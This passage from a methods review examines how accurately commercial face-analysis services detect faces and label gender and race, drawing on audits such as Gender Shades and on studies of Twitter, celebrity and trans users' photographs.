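A service can also miss women and men at different rates. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested a Google feature, since removed, that found people in an image and tagged them as men or women. In official portraits of members of the US Congress, it recognised 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women. In photographs the politicians had tweeted, it recognised 45.3% of the men that human coders saw and 25.8% of the women. The feature rarely tagged a man or woman whom the coders had not seen, so it overlooked most of the missing women rather than tagging them as men. At the rates for tweeted photographs, a collection with equal numbers of pictures of men and women would appear to be 36% women. This feature looked for whole people, so the figures do not carry over to face detectors.

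### Blurred, dark and grainy pictures

Picture quality is a likely cause of unequal losses. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested the detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in May 2021 on 66,662 images from four research datasets. They made 75 damaged copies of each image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, graininess and snow, at five levels of severity. They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original.

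Errors were more common for older people in every dataset and every service. In the Adience dataset, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. Differences by gender presentation were smaller. In Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid actors, the error rate was 9.6% for men's faces and 8.9% for women's. Two other datasets showed gaps of one to two percentage points in the same direction, and the fourth showed no difference. The error rate in Casual Conversations was also higher for people with darker skin (9.7%) than for people with lighter skin (8.5%). The difference by lighting was larger, at 12.5% for dimly lit faces and 7.8% for brightly lit ones.

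Gaps of this size have little effect on totals. If every error were a lost face, a collection with equal numbers of men and women would come out at 50.2% women. The test probably understates the problem, though, because it treats the service's result on the original image as correct. A face that the service misses in both versions doesn't count as an error.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three detectors from academic research and compared the positions of the boxes as well as their number. Image damage affected masculine-presenting people more in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and feminine-presenting people more in four. All six detectors did worse on darker skin. The commercial detectors were no less biased than the academic ones, so running an open model does not avoid the problem.

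These results point the opposite way from Schwemmer and colleagues' finding that women were missed more often. The tests measured different things, and a researcher can't assume which group a detector will miss more often. Google's *Face Detection* describes tests of how often its model misses faces by perceived gender, age and skin tone, and provides downloadable results, but a test on the researcher's own pictures is more relevant.

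Image damage also makes gender labels less accurate. Dooley and colleagues found that Amazon's label disagreed with the actors' self-reported gender for 9.1% of the original images and 21.6% of the damaged copies. A blurred face that the service detects is therefore more likely than a clear one to be counted under the wrong gender.

### What to report

Readers can judge these losses only if a study gives the number of items left after every step. *Characterizing Interconnections and Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (2018) does this for the data of Messias and colleagues in a three-line table: 6 million users, 1.9 million with a profile image and 1.6 million with one face. A fuller version would have a separate line for each of the following:

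- duplicates
- accounts with no picture or only the default one
- pictures that changed or disappeared before the download
- downloads and calls to the service that failed
- pictures in which the service found no face
- pictures with several faces, or only faces below the minimum size
- pictures with a usable face.

Failed calls need to be counted separately from images in which the service found no face. If a program stores a blank row for both, a network fault during one night's run will look like a batch of photographs without people.

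Studies should also report how the items they kept differ from those they lost. Twitter supplied the user's follower count with each tweet, so Messias and colleagues could have compared the followers of the 1.7 million users they kept with those of the 4.6 million they lost, which bears directly on their question. First names offer a rough check on gender for accounts that show one. If women's names make up 50% of the recognisable names among the kept accounts but 40% among the lost ones, the study overstates the share of women.

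For a photograph archive, the obvious things to compare are the year, newspaper section and image size. Suppose a newspaper has equal numbers of faces from the 1960s and the 2010s, and women make up 20% of the older faces and 40% of the newer ones. If the detector finds half of the older faces and 90% of the newer ones, women make up 33% of the pooled detected faces instead of 30%, even though the detector is equally likely to find men and women within each decade. Reporting each decade separately removes that error.

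If nothing else is known about the lost items, the researcher can still describe the result accurately by writing, for example, "Of the Gab users with a recognisable face in their profile picture, Face++ labelled 67% as male."

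## How often the gender and race labels are right

When a service detects a face, it usually labels the gender correctly. In published tests of Face++, Amazon and Microsoft, between 84% and 100% of the gender labels on detected faces matched the reference labels. Race labels are less accurate, at 79%, 88% and 93% in three tests of Face++. Much of the variation comes from how researchers built the tests. Scores are highest for clear portraits of well-known people, but few large collections consist of such portraits.

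### Gender

In 2018, Jung and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using the celebrity headshots, the IMDb-Wiki photographs and the 373 Twitter pictures. The reference labels came from public records for the first two sets and from annotators' unanimous judgments for the third. The table gives the share of detected faces that each service labelled correctly.

| Service | 100 celebrities | IMDb-Wiki | Twitter |
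|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Amazon | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| Face++ | 100% | 92% | 93% |
| IBM | 95% | 70% | 78% |

Face++ and Microsoft made no mistakes on the headshots and Amazon made one, so the headshots barely distinguish the services. IMDb-Wiki is a harder and far larger test. Face++ gave the wrong gender to about 2,600 of the 32,769 faces it found there, an error rate more than twice Microsoft's. IBM scored low partly because the team counted every gender score of 0.0 as an error.

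Some of the other errors may come from the reference labels. IMDb-Wiki records the details of one named person per photograph, and some photographs show several people. But such errors can't be common among the faces Microsoft found, because its labels matched the records 97% of the time.

Results for ordinary Twitter users vary more. Chakraborty and colleagues drew 100 pictures at random from their collection and compared Face++'s gender labels with those of three volunteers. The volunteers agreed with each other on all 100 pictures, and Face++ matched them on 88.

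That is five points below the 93% that Face++ scored on Twitter pictures in 2018. With only 100 pictures, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The 2018 team dropped every picture on which its workers disagreed, but this filter is unlikely to explain the gap. It would have removed none of Chakraborty and colleagues' pictures, because their volunteers never disagreed about gender.

In their 2016 study of New York Twitter users, An and Weber based their reference labels for gender on words in the users' profile descriptions, such as "wife", "mom" and "girl" or "husband", "dad" and "guy", without using annotators. Face++ labelled 82% of the 2,433 women and 86% of the 2,033 men correctly, or 84% overall.

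This check is easy to run but crude. It counts a woman who writes that she loves her husband as a man unless she also uses one of the female words. An and Weber acknowledged a similar flaw in the study's search for ages, which picked up phrases such as "20 years experience".

The check also tests more than the other studies do, because the reference label describes the account holder, who may not be the person in the picture. Jung and colleagues (2017) checked pictures manually and found that about 85% of those with one detected face plausibly showed the account holder. Suppose Face++ labels 93% of those correctly and matches the account holder's gender by chance in half of the remaining 15%. Its labels would then be right for about 87% of account holders, close to what An and Weber found. For a study that counts users, a figure in the mid-eighties may therefore be more realistic than 93%,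 even if Face++ labels 93% of faces correctly.

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, used Face++ to infer the gender, race and age of users in a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. They checked 50 users in each of five languages against the majority view of three paid annotators, who had passed test questions. Gender was right for 94% of the 250 users, ranging from 90% for Spanish to 98% for Italian and Polish, a difference of four users out of 50. The Polish users were also an unusual group, because their tweets came from some of the country's most popular accounts, whose owners probably have better photographs than most people.

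### Faces the service did not find

All the gender scores above leave out faces that the service missed. The 2021 version of *FairFace* shows how much this can matter. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran four commercial services between 13 and 16 August 2019 on 7,476 faces from their own dataset, most of which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The sample had equal numbers from each of seven race groups, both genders and each adult age group. It left out people under 20 because the researchers often couldn't determine their gender from the picture.

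Three paid workers had labelled each face, and the researchers accepted any answer that at least two gave. They then trained a model on these answers and rechecked by hand every face on which the model and the workers differed. The reference labels therefore record perceived gender, and they were checked more than those in the other studies.

| Service | Faces found | Right, of faces found | Right, of all faces |
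|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| IBM | 99% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Face++ | 99% | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Microsoft | 83% | 97.5% | 80.6% |

Microsoft ranks first or last depending on whether a missed face counts as an error. The paper reports that Microsoft found 81% of the faces, but the paper's figures for the 14 groups average 83%, which also fits the two accuracy scores. Another detector had already found a face in every test picture, so these faces were not unusually hard to detect.

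The same adjustment changes the ranking in the 2018 comparison. Multiplying each service's detection rate on IMDb-Wiki by its gender accuracy gives the share of all the photographs that ended up with a correct label:

- Amazon: 73%
- Microsoft: 69%
- Face++: 57%
- IBM: 56%

Both ways of scoring are valid. The score on detected faces shows how far to trust a label the service returns, while the score on all faces shows how much of the collection the service has labelled correctly.

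In 2018 Face++ found the fewest faces in IMDb-Wiki, and probably the easiest ones, but it made more errors than Amazon and Microsoft. A fairer test would have scored all four services on the 27,641 photographs in which they all found a face.

On detected faces, Microsoft ranked first and Amazon second in both IMDb-Wiki and the 2019 test, with Face++ behind them each time. The order held across very different pictures, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference in quality at the time. IBM rose from 70% to 91%, but readers can't tell whether the service improved or the 2018 rule about scores of 0.0 explains the change. The ranking is of limited use for new studies because Microsoft and IBM no longer sell gender labels.

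Kärkkäinen and Joo also ran their own open classifier, FairFace, on the 7,476 faces and got 98%. They present this as an upper bound because they had trained the classifier on the same dataset. On pictures from other sources, its gender accuracy averaged 95% across race groups. A researcher who chooses FairFace over a commercial service should expect accuracy closer to 95%.

### Asking annotators to approve the answer

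Outside the celebrity headshots, Face++ scored best in the study with the weakest design. *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces BiasPainter, a tool that tests image generators for social bias. It gives a generator a photograph and an instruction such as "a person who is a lawyer", then uses Face++ to check whether the person's gender has changed. To show that Face++ was reliable, the team ran it on 54 portraits from the public dataset VGGFace2 and asked ten students whether each answer was acceptable. The students accepted all 54 gender labels.

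The students saw Face++'s answer before they gave their own. Someone shown an ambiguous face already labelled "Female" only has to decide whether there is a reason to object, so this method will nearly always produce more agreement than showing the face alone. Collecting the students' labels first and then comparing them with Face++'s would have taken no more work.

The choice of pictures also made the test easier. The team describes the 54 as a random selection, but file names such as "AsianFemaleElderly1" suggest otherwise. There are three pictures for every combination of three races, two genders and three age groups, the same mix as in the team's 54 starting photographs for BiasPainter. The team had chosen those by hand and checked that each person clearly fitted the category.

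The file names provide a check that doesn't depend on the students. All 54 labels match the gender in the file name, so Face++ seems to have made no mistakes. But these were clear portraits that somebody had already sorted into men and women, and even a service that mislabels one face in twenty would sometimes get 54 in a row right.

The paper's second check has a better design. Five annotators looked at pairs of pictures, each an original and a generated version, and chose the gender of both people from a list of options. The team used the same method for changes in age and skin tone, with 100 pairs for each attribute. BiasPainter agreed with the annotators in 90.8% of cases overall. The paper gives no separate result for gender, and the skin-tone measure does not use Face++, so the 90.8% is weak evidence of the service's accuracy.

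### Two race figures for Face++

Face++ was the only service in the 2018 comparison that returned a race. Jung and colleagues tested it on the 100 celebrities and found 93% of the race labels correct. A year earlier, Chakraborty and colleagues had tested the same service on their 100 Twitter pictures and found 79% correct.

Samples of 100 are small, but a gap of 14 points is more than chance would usually produce. The two tests differ in several ways:

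- **Photographs.** The celebrities had clear headshots, while Twitter users upload whatever they like.
- **People.** The 2018 team chose 33 white, 33 Black and 34 Asian celebrities, so everybody in the test belonged to one of the three categories that Face++ could return. A random draw of American Twitter users includes people who fit none of them.
- **Reference labels.** The celebrities' race came from public records. On Twitter, the three volunteers sometimes disagreed about race, so some of the 21 mismatches are probably pictures on which people differ too.

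The mix of races also affects accuracy. Face++ labelled 68% of the Twitter users in Chakraborty and colleagues' collection as white. If that is roughly right, a program that labelled every face "White" would score about 68% on a random sample, but 33% on the celebrities. The kappa formula used earlier for annotators corrects for this. If the true shares are close to those Face++ reported, its kappa is about 0.9 for the celebrities and 0.57 for the Twitter pictures, a wider gap than the one between its accuracies of 93% and 79%.

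Picture quality may not explain the whole difference. In a larger study, *Automated classification of demographics from face images*, Jaeger, Sleegers and Evans (2020) tested Face++ and Kairos on 2,805 images from two face databases and found similar accuracy on standardised photographs and more variable ones. Accuracy was lower for Hispanic and Asian people than for Black and white people, and Kairos generally did better than Face++. If this result holds for Twitter, the celebrities' neat fit with the three categories may have helped Face++ at least as much as their good photographs did.

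For a collection of ordinary pictures, 79% is the better guide. Chakraborty and colleagues drew their sample from the collection they were analysing, so it included the same kind of blurred selfies and a similar mix of people. The celebrity figure is closer to what a researcher could expect from official portraits of politicians, for example, if nearly all the politicians fit Face++'s categories.

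The difference matters for that study's results. Face++ labelled 18.3% of the US Twitter users as Asian, compared with 4.8% of the US population, and Chakraborty and colleagues took this to reflect who uses Twitter. But if Face++ mislabelled one in ten white faces as Asian, that alone would add about seven percentage points to the Asian share in a collection with the country's racial makeup. The team reported only overall accuracy for race, so readers can't tell how much of the excess comes from labelling errors.

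### Fewer categories, higher scores

Huang and colleagues obtained the third race figure for Face++, 88%, from 250 users, using only two categories, white and non-white. If Face++ labels a Black user "Asian", the label counts as right because both are non-white. The team chose two categories partly because race is harder to infer accurately.

The results by language also show how much the base rate can flatter a score:

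| Language | Share of users Face++ labelled white | Race labels that matched the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 98% | 96% |
| Polish | 90% | 96% |
| Spanish | 55% | 82% |
| Portuguese | 51% | 78% |
| English | 51% | 90% |

Face++ scored highest in the two languages where it labelled nearly everybody white. If 98% of the Italian users really are white, labelling every user white would have been as accurate as using Face++. The Spanish and Portuguese scores are more informative and are close to the 79% that Chakraborty and colleagues found with three categories.

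More categories make the task harder. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three equally common categories and a seventh of the time with seven. The first version of *FairFace* reports that its seven-category classifier put 89% of Asian people in Twitter photos in the right category when East Asian and Southeast Asian counted as one. When the two counted separately, it was right for 71% of East Asian and 47% of Southeast Asian people in the same photos.

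In the same tests, accuracy again depended on the source of the pictures. The researchers ran the classifier on 5,000 faces from tweets, 8,000 from news outlets and 8,000 from pictures of protests and other crowds, all labelled by paid workers. It got the race right for 73% of the Twitter faces, 87% of the news faces and 85% of the protest faces. The 14-point gap between Twitter and the news is the same size as the gap between the two Face++ figures, although the causes may differ. The tweets came from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, so the Twitter and news sets differed in the people shown as well as in the kind of photograph.

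### How old the evidence is

No published test of a commercial service's gender or race labels seems to have been run in 2025 or 2026. Rondina and colleagues posted their paper in February 2025, but it first appeared at a 2023 conference and cites Clarifai documentation from November 2021. They found that Rekognition gave the right gender for 97% of 200 faces from UTKFace, a public dataset, and Clarifai for 98%. They had picked some of the best-quality images in the dataset, so these figures should be grouped with those for celebrity headshots. On 200 faces of people with Down syndrome, Rekognition was right for 93% and Clarifai for 91%.

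The most recent test with a known run date is in *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024), which ran 1,492 portraits through Rekognition, Face++, Kairos and the open model DeepFace between December 2022 and May 2023. The portraits came from seven psychology databases and showed people with neutral expressions. The test's reference labels are the strongest of any test here for studies of identity, because the people pictured had stated their own gender and race.

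Even with good photographs, every system did worst on Black women, and DeepFace labelled only 20% of them correctly. Kairos did much better, correctly identifying the gender of 309 of the 331 Black women and men (93%). Owens and colleagues concluded that the biases researchers had reported in 2018 remained.

These dates leave a gap of more than three years for Rekognition and Face++, the two services most researchers would now consider for gender. Amazon and Megvii may have improved their classifiers since then, or replaced them several times. For race, the Face++ figures are mainly useful for judging older studies, because Megvii no longer lists a race label.

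### Choosing a figure to quote

The table shows the overall results for Face++, which researchers have tested more often than any other service. The scores cover only faces that Face++ detected.

| Test | Published | Pictures | Reference label | Faces | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and Weber | 2016 | Twitter, New York | Words in the user's profile | 4,466 | 84% | Not tested |
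| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2017 | Twitter, random | Majority of three volunteers | 100 | 88% | 79% |
| Jung and colleagues | 2018 | Celebrity headshots | Public records | 100 | 100% | 93% |
| Jung and colleagues | 2018 | IMDb-Wiki | Public records | 32,769 | 92% | Not tested |
| Jung and colleagues | 2018 | Twitter, filtered | Three workers who all agreed | 373 | 93% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | 2020 | Twitter, five languages | Majority of three annotators | 250 | 94% | 88% (two categories) |
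| *FairFace* | 2021 (run in 2019) | Mostly Flickr, balanced | Two of three workers, rechecked | about 7,430 | 90% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Chosen portraits | Ten students who saw the answer | 54 | 100% | Not tested |

Figures like these lose their context as one paper cites another. Huang and colleagues justified using Face++ by citing the 2018 comparison as evidence that it was the most accurate tool on Twitter data. In that comparison, Face++ ranked third of four tools for gender on the Twitter pictures. It ranked first only in finding faces, and its perfect score there may come from how the 2018 team selected the pictures. Huang and colleagues also quoted 93% for gender and 92% for ethnicity from the same paper, but its race figure was 93% and came from pictures of celebrities.

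*Unmasking LAION-5B* has a similar weakness. It supports its choice of FairFace and DeepFace with accuracy figures from earlier benchmarks, including 97% for DeepFace on gender, measured on IMDb-Wiki. DeepFace got 81% on the Chicago Face Database portraits in the 2026 study of AI-generated faces. Neither score comes from captioned web images like those in LAION-5B, so finding out how accurate DeepFace is on such images requires checking a sample of them.

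## Whose gender is mislabelled

A service can have high overall accuracy and still often mislabel one group. In a 2017 test, Microsoft, Face++ and IBM gave the right gender for 94%, 90% and 88% of all faces, but they mislabelled between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women.

### Darker-skinned women

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three services on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women hold many of the seats there and the populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to estimate skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The reference gender labels came from each person's name, title (such as Mr or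 Ms) and appearance in the portrait.

Earlier test sets contained too few darker-skinned women to reveal a problem. They made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a face dataset from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A service could have mislabelled every one of them and still scored 95.6% overall. When NIST studied gender classifiers in 2015, it compared people from ten places, none in Africa or the Caribbean.

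The table shows the share of each group that each service mislabelled in April and May 2017.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the parliamentarians but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Neither gender nor skin type alone accounts for this. Face++ was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned women, and it mislabelled darker-skinned women almost six times as often as lighter-skinned women.

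The paper's error rate for each group should be read as the share of that group that the service mislabelled. The paper defines the rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally be the share of, for example, "Female" labels that are wrong. But the group figures are consistent with the overall error only if they are shares of each group.

### How unequal errors shift the share of women

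Suppose women make up a share p of a collection, and the service mislabels a share w of the women and a share m of the men. Then

share labelled "Female" = p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × m

Across all the parliamentarians, Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men. At these rates, it would label 39.7% of the faces "Female" in a collection with equal numbers of women and men, although 89% of its labels would be right. If it mislabelled 11% of each gender instead, it would be just as accurate but would label exactly 50% of the faces "Female".

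Comparisons between groups can be even further off. If a Senegalese and a Finnish newspaper both showed women and men equally often, Face++ would put women at 33% in the Senegalese paper and 47% in the Finnish one, given its error rates for darker and lighter faces. The researcher would report a 14-point gap that doesn't exist. Within one country, if a magazine begins to print more pictures of darker-skinned people, its share of women will seem to fall even when it hasn't.

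A researcher can correct for such errors after checking a sample by hand, but the sample has to include enough people from each group to measure that group's error rate.

### What the companies fixed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publication. All three released new versions of their services within about seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. It again excluded faces that a service failed to detect.

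| Service | Darker women mislabelled, 2017 | Darker women mislabelled, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%. The companies named in the first study had improved a great deal, while Amazon performed about as well as Face++ and IBM had a year earlier. IBM claimed a much lower error rate on darker-skinned women, 3.5%, from its own version of the test. It had counted only labels with at least 99% confidence, whereas the audit counted every label.

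Amazon objected that the audit had tested face analysis instead of face recognition and hadn't used the latest version of Rekognition. The distinction matters in the debate about policing, because the police use face recognition to look for suspects. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to count women, since gender labels come from face analysis. When the American Civil Liberties Union criticised Rekognition earlier, Amazon argued more broadly that "our quality of life would be much worse today" if society outlawed new technology because some people could abuse it.

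The companies' classifiers might also have improved only on these portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru had described their test set in enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune a classifier to it, a risk that Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged.

*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on 597 studio portraits of Americans from the Chicago Face Database. Face++ was 21 percentage points less accurate on Black women than on white, Latino and Asian men, the groups it labelled best. The gap was 8 points for Amazon and 1 point for Microsoft. The portraits are sharp and evenly lit, so Face++'s 4% error on darker-skinned women parliamentarians in 2018 was a poor guide to its accuracy on other Black women. Black women also fared worst in the later tests by Owens and colleagues.

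The gap almost disappears with famous people. Jaiswal and colleagues tested the three services on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities and found that each service's accuracy in labelling gender differed by at most 2.5 percentage points among Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

Men can also be the group that a service mislabels most often. On 7,000 faces from the FairFace dataset, Amazon's accuracy was 10 points lower for Southeast Asian men than for Middle Eastern women. The researchers reported a larger gap for Microsoft, whose accuracy was 20 points lower for Black men than for Latina women, but Microsoft detected only 5,717 of the 7,000 faces. Its accuracy of about 80% is close to its detection rate of 82%, so the researchers seem to have counted undetected faces as mislabelled.

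### Photographs and skin tone

Several things might explain why services mislabel darker-skinned women so often, and researchers have tested some of them.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the errors, because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and the African portraits in the parliamentary set tended to have lower resolution and more variation in pose than the European ones. They looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits matched the European ones in resolution and had the most consistent pose and lighting. The error rates for darker-skinned women hardly changed, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No service mislabelled any of the lighter-skinned South African women, but there were only about 27 of them. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification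 Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, quote these South African figures as if they covered all six countries.

The 2018 results are further evidence that the photographs did not cause the errors. Microsoft cut its error rate on the same portraits of darker-skinned women from 21% to 1.5%, so the portraits must have contained enough information for a better classifier to label nearly all of them correctly.

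Skin tone itself is harder to isolate, because people with darker skin also differ from people with lighter skin in hairstyle, face shape and much else. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) changed only the skin tone of each face. Most of the team worked at IBM Research, and they tested IBM's own service on 1,204 portraits they had collected to resemble the parliamentary set. They found that skin tones in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so they could lighten or darken a face by adjusting its brightness.

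Muthukumar and colleagues used two methods to change the skin tone in photos of women. One shifted all the brightness values by the same amount, which was quick but sometimes looked unnatural. The other, optimal transport, rearranged the brightness values to match those of a different skin tone and looked more realistic. Of 212 darker-skinned women, 5 with the simple shift and 9 with optimal transport received the right label only after lightening. Darkening the photos of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the shift and two with optimal transport. The researchers concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect on gender labelling.

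That is a little too strong. IBM's service had mislabelled 17.5% of the darker-skinned women, or about 37 of 212, so nine corrected labels would be about a quarter of those errors. Skin tone clearly isn't the main cause in this experiment, but it may contribute to the errors for some faces.

### Hair and make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the women whom IBM's service labelled male had short hair, so they sorted all the women by hair length.

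| Hair | Darker women labelled correctly | Lighter women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in the set, at 72% compared with 46%. If they had worn it only as often as the lighter-skinned women did, the service would have labelled about 84% of them correctly instead of 80%. The corresponding figure for lighter-skinned women is 95%. The difference in how often the two groups wore short hair therefore explains only about 4 of the 15 points between them. (These totals, worked out from the table, are slightly lower than the overall accuracies in the paper.)

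To remove hair altogether, the team cropped the portraits to the face. They could not restrict the analysis by IBM's service to such a small area, so they trained new classifiers. These were still less accurate for darker-skinned women. One built on IBM's face features labelled 66% of darker-skinned women correctly, compared with 81% of lighter-skinned women. The team concluded that hair length is not the cause of the unequal accuracy.

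The experiment shows that a gap can arise without information about hair. But it reveals little about how much IBM's finished service relied on hair, and a 17-point difference between long-haired and short-haired darker women suggests that it did to some extent. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) describes an experiment in which Balakrishnan and colleagues altered attributes of faces in images. They found that hair length, facial hair and age affected gender errors, while skin colour did not. The two teams therefore agree about skin but disagree about hair. A researcher whose collection includes many women with short hair should include some of them in any hand check.

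The evidence on make-up is more indirect. Muthukumar and colleagues couldn't look inside IBM's service, so they trained their own classifier on photographs of celebrities. They then searched each portrait for the smallest part that was enough to produce the same label. This was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, whose lips were often pink or red, and the nose and forehead for men. The team suspected that the classifier had learned to treat make-up as a sign of a woman because celebrities wear more of it in photographs than most people do.

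Nobody in this study removed a woman's make-up and tested her face again, so that explanation remains a plausible guess. The classifier also differed from IBM's commercial service, correctly labelling 70.5% of darker-skinned women compared with IBM's 82.5%. Rondina and colleagues nevertheless cite the finding as evidence of which features commercial services use.

### Training data

Many researchers blame unbalanced training data for these errors. Popular collections of training photographs consist largely of light-skinned celebrities, and a classifier that has seen few darker-skinned women may not learn to label them well. The companies' rapid improvement after 2017 fits this explanation. IBM stressed that AI systems are only as good as their training data. But the companies haven't published what they changed, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement came from new data.

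Krishnan and colleagues found that training on balanced data did not close the accuracy gaps between groups in five open classifiers. They trained each one on 86,744 faces from FairFace, which is roughly balanced by gender and race, and tested it on another 10,954. One classifier labelled 56% of women and about 87% of men correctly. The other four labelled 80% to 84% of Black women correctly, compared with 86% to 90% of Black men and 90% to 94% of white women.

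Krishnan and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,143 faces from UTKFace, 41% of them women's. The average accuracy gap between men and women grew from 7 points to 18, and accuracy on Black women fell to 61%. They attributed the change to the skewed data, but the training set was also less than an eighth the size of the FairFace one. Black women's share of the training set rose from 7% to 11%, while their number fell from 6,137 to 1,134. A classifier may need many varied examples of a group, whatever the group's share of the total.

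The design of the classifier matters too. After training on the same FairFace data, ResNet-50 correctly classified 94% of men and 89% of women, while VGG-16 did slightly better on women than on men. A researcher who switches from one open model to another can therefore change which gender is mislabelled more often in the same photographs.

Krishnan and colleagues also compared the positions of 68 points on faces from each race group and found that the positions for Black women and Black men overlapped heavily. They suggested that this similarity makes Black women harder to classify. The evidence is thin, because the positions also change with the angle of the head, and the researchers did not test whether the overlapping faces were the mislabelled ones.

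### Transgender men and women

Scheuerman and colleagues used the hashtags people gave their own Instagram photographs as the reference labels. They kept only clear pictures of a single person with at least three quarters of the face visible, so the photographs were fairly easy for the services to analyse. The table shows how many of each hashtag's 350 photographs the services labelled correctly, counting "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

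| Service | #woman | #transwoman | #man | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 77.4% | 98.3% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 87.1% | 99.4% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 70.5% |

The paper lists only 100 #woman photographs for Microsoft and gives no reason. The team left out Face++ because the service reserved the right to use the photographs for its own research and products.

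Every service mislabelled trans people more often than cis people, and trans men most often. Amazon labelled 134 of the 350 trans men as female. Scheuerman and colleagues think the training data probably included few trans people and a narrower range of men than of women, but they had no access to that data.

The hashtags separate the groups only roughly. Many trans men call themselves men, so some #man photographs may show trans men, and some #woman photographs may likewise show trans women. The true gap between trans and cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth) would then be somewhat wider than the table shows. Hashtags may also select for particular pictures, since someone who posts under #transman may be writing about an early stage of transition.

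Errors of this kind hardly change the totals in a general collection. If trans men were 1% of the people, an error rate of 30% would change the share of women by only 0.3 percentage points. In a study of a trans community, the same errors would ruin the results, because at Amazon's error rate 38 of every 100 trans men would be counted as women.

Some of these labels may match the gender most observers would perceive, which would make them correct in a study of perceived gender. The Instagram data can't show how many, because nobody recorded how observers perceived the people in the photographs.

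### Non-binary people

The remaining 1,050 photographs carried the hashtags #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender. Scheuerman and colleagues scored every service 0% on them, because the services can return only two genders and neither is correct. If these photographs count equally with the rest, the services were right about roughly half of the whole set.

The services still label non-binary people as male or female, which inflates the totals for men and women. One person who identified as genderqueer had written in capital letters that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", and every service labelled their photograph female. Another person, who identified as agender, wore a T-shirt reading "not cis". Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft labelled that photograph male, and Amazon labelled it female.

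Adding a third gender label wouldn't stop the mislabelling. In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) distinguish between sex, which is biological, gender, which is how people understand themselves, and gender expression, which is how they present themselves to others. A photograph can show gender expression, but many non-binary people look the way others expect a man or a woman to look. Some people also reject all gender categories, so no list of labels would include a correct one for them.

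Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the label a system gives them. This could work in an app, where the person sees the result, but not in a study of a million profile pictures whose owners don't know that anyone has labelled them. A researcher can instead collect stated genders or pronouns from profiles, where users give them, and state that the totals for men and women include an unknown number of non-binary people.

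### People with Down syndrome

Rondina and colleagues found that Amazon and Clarifai labelled gender less accurately for people with Down syndrome than for a control group, and almost the whole difference came from men and boys. Each service labelled 85 of 100 males with Down syndrome correctly, compared with 94 (Amazon) and 97 (Clarifai) of 100 males in the control group. Amazon made no mistakes on the 100 females with Down syndrome, so it labelled 57.5% of the 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome as female, when the true share was 50%.

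All the males the services mislabelled were children or teenagers. Age may explain part of the gap, since boys' faces are harder to tell from girls' than men's are from women's. The control group also included children, but the researchers knew the ages of only 66 of the 100 males with Down syndrome, so they couldn't match the two groups closely. The pictures of people with Down syndrome also came from web searches and stock-photo sites instead of a research dataset.

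Discarding low-confidence labels would have removed only some of these errors, because about 5% of the labels for males with Down syndrome were wrong at a confidence of 99% or more.

### Generated faces

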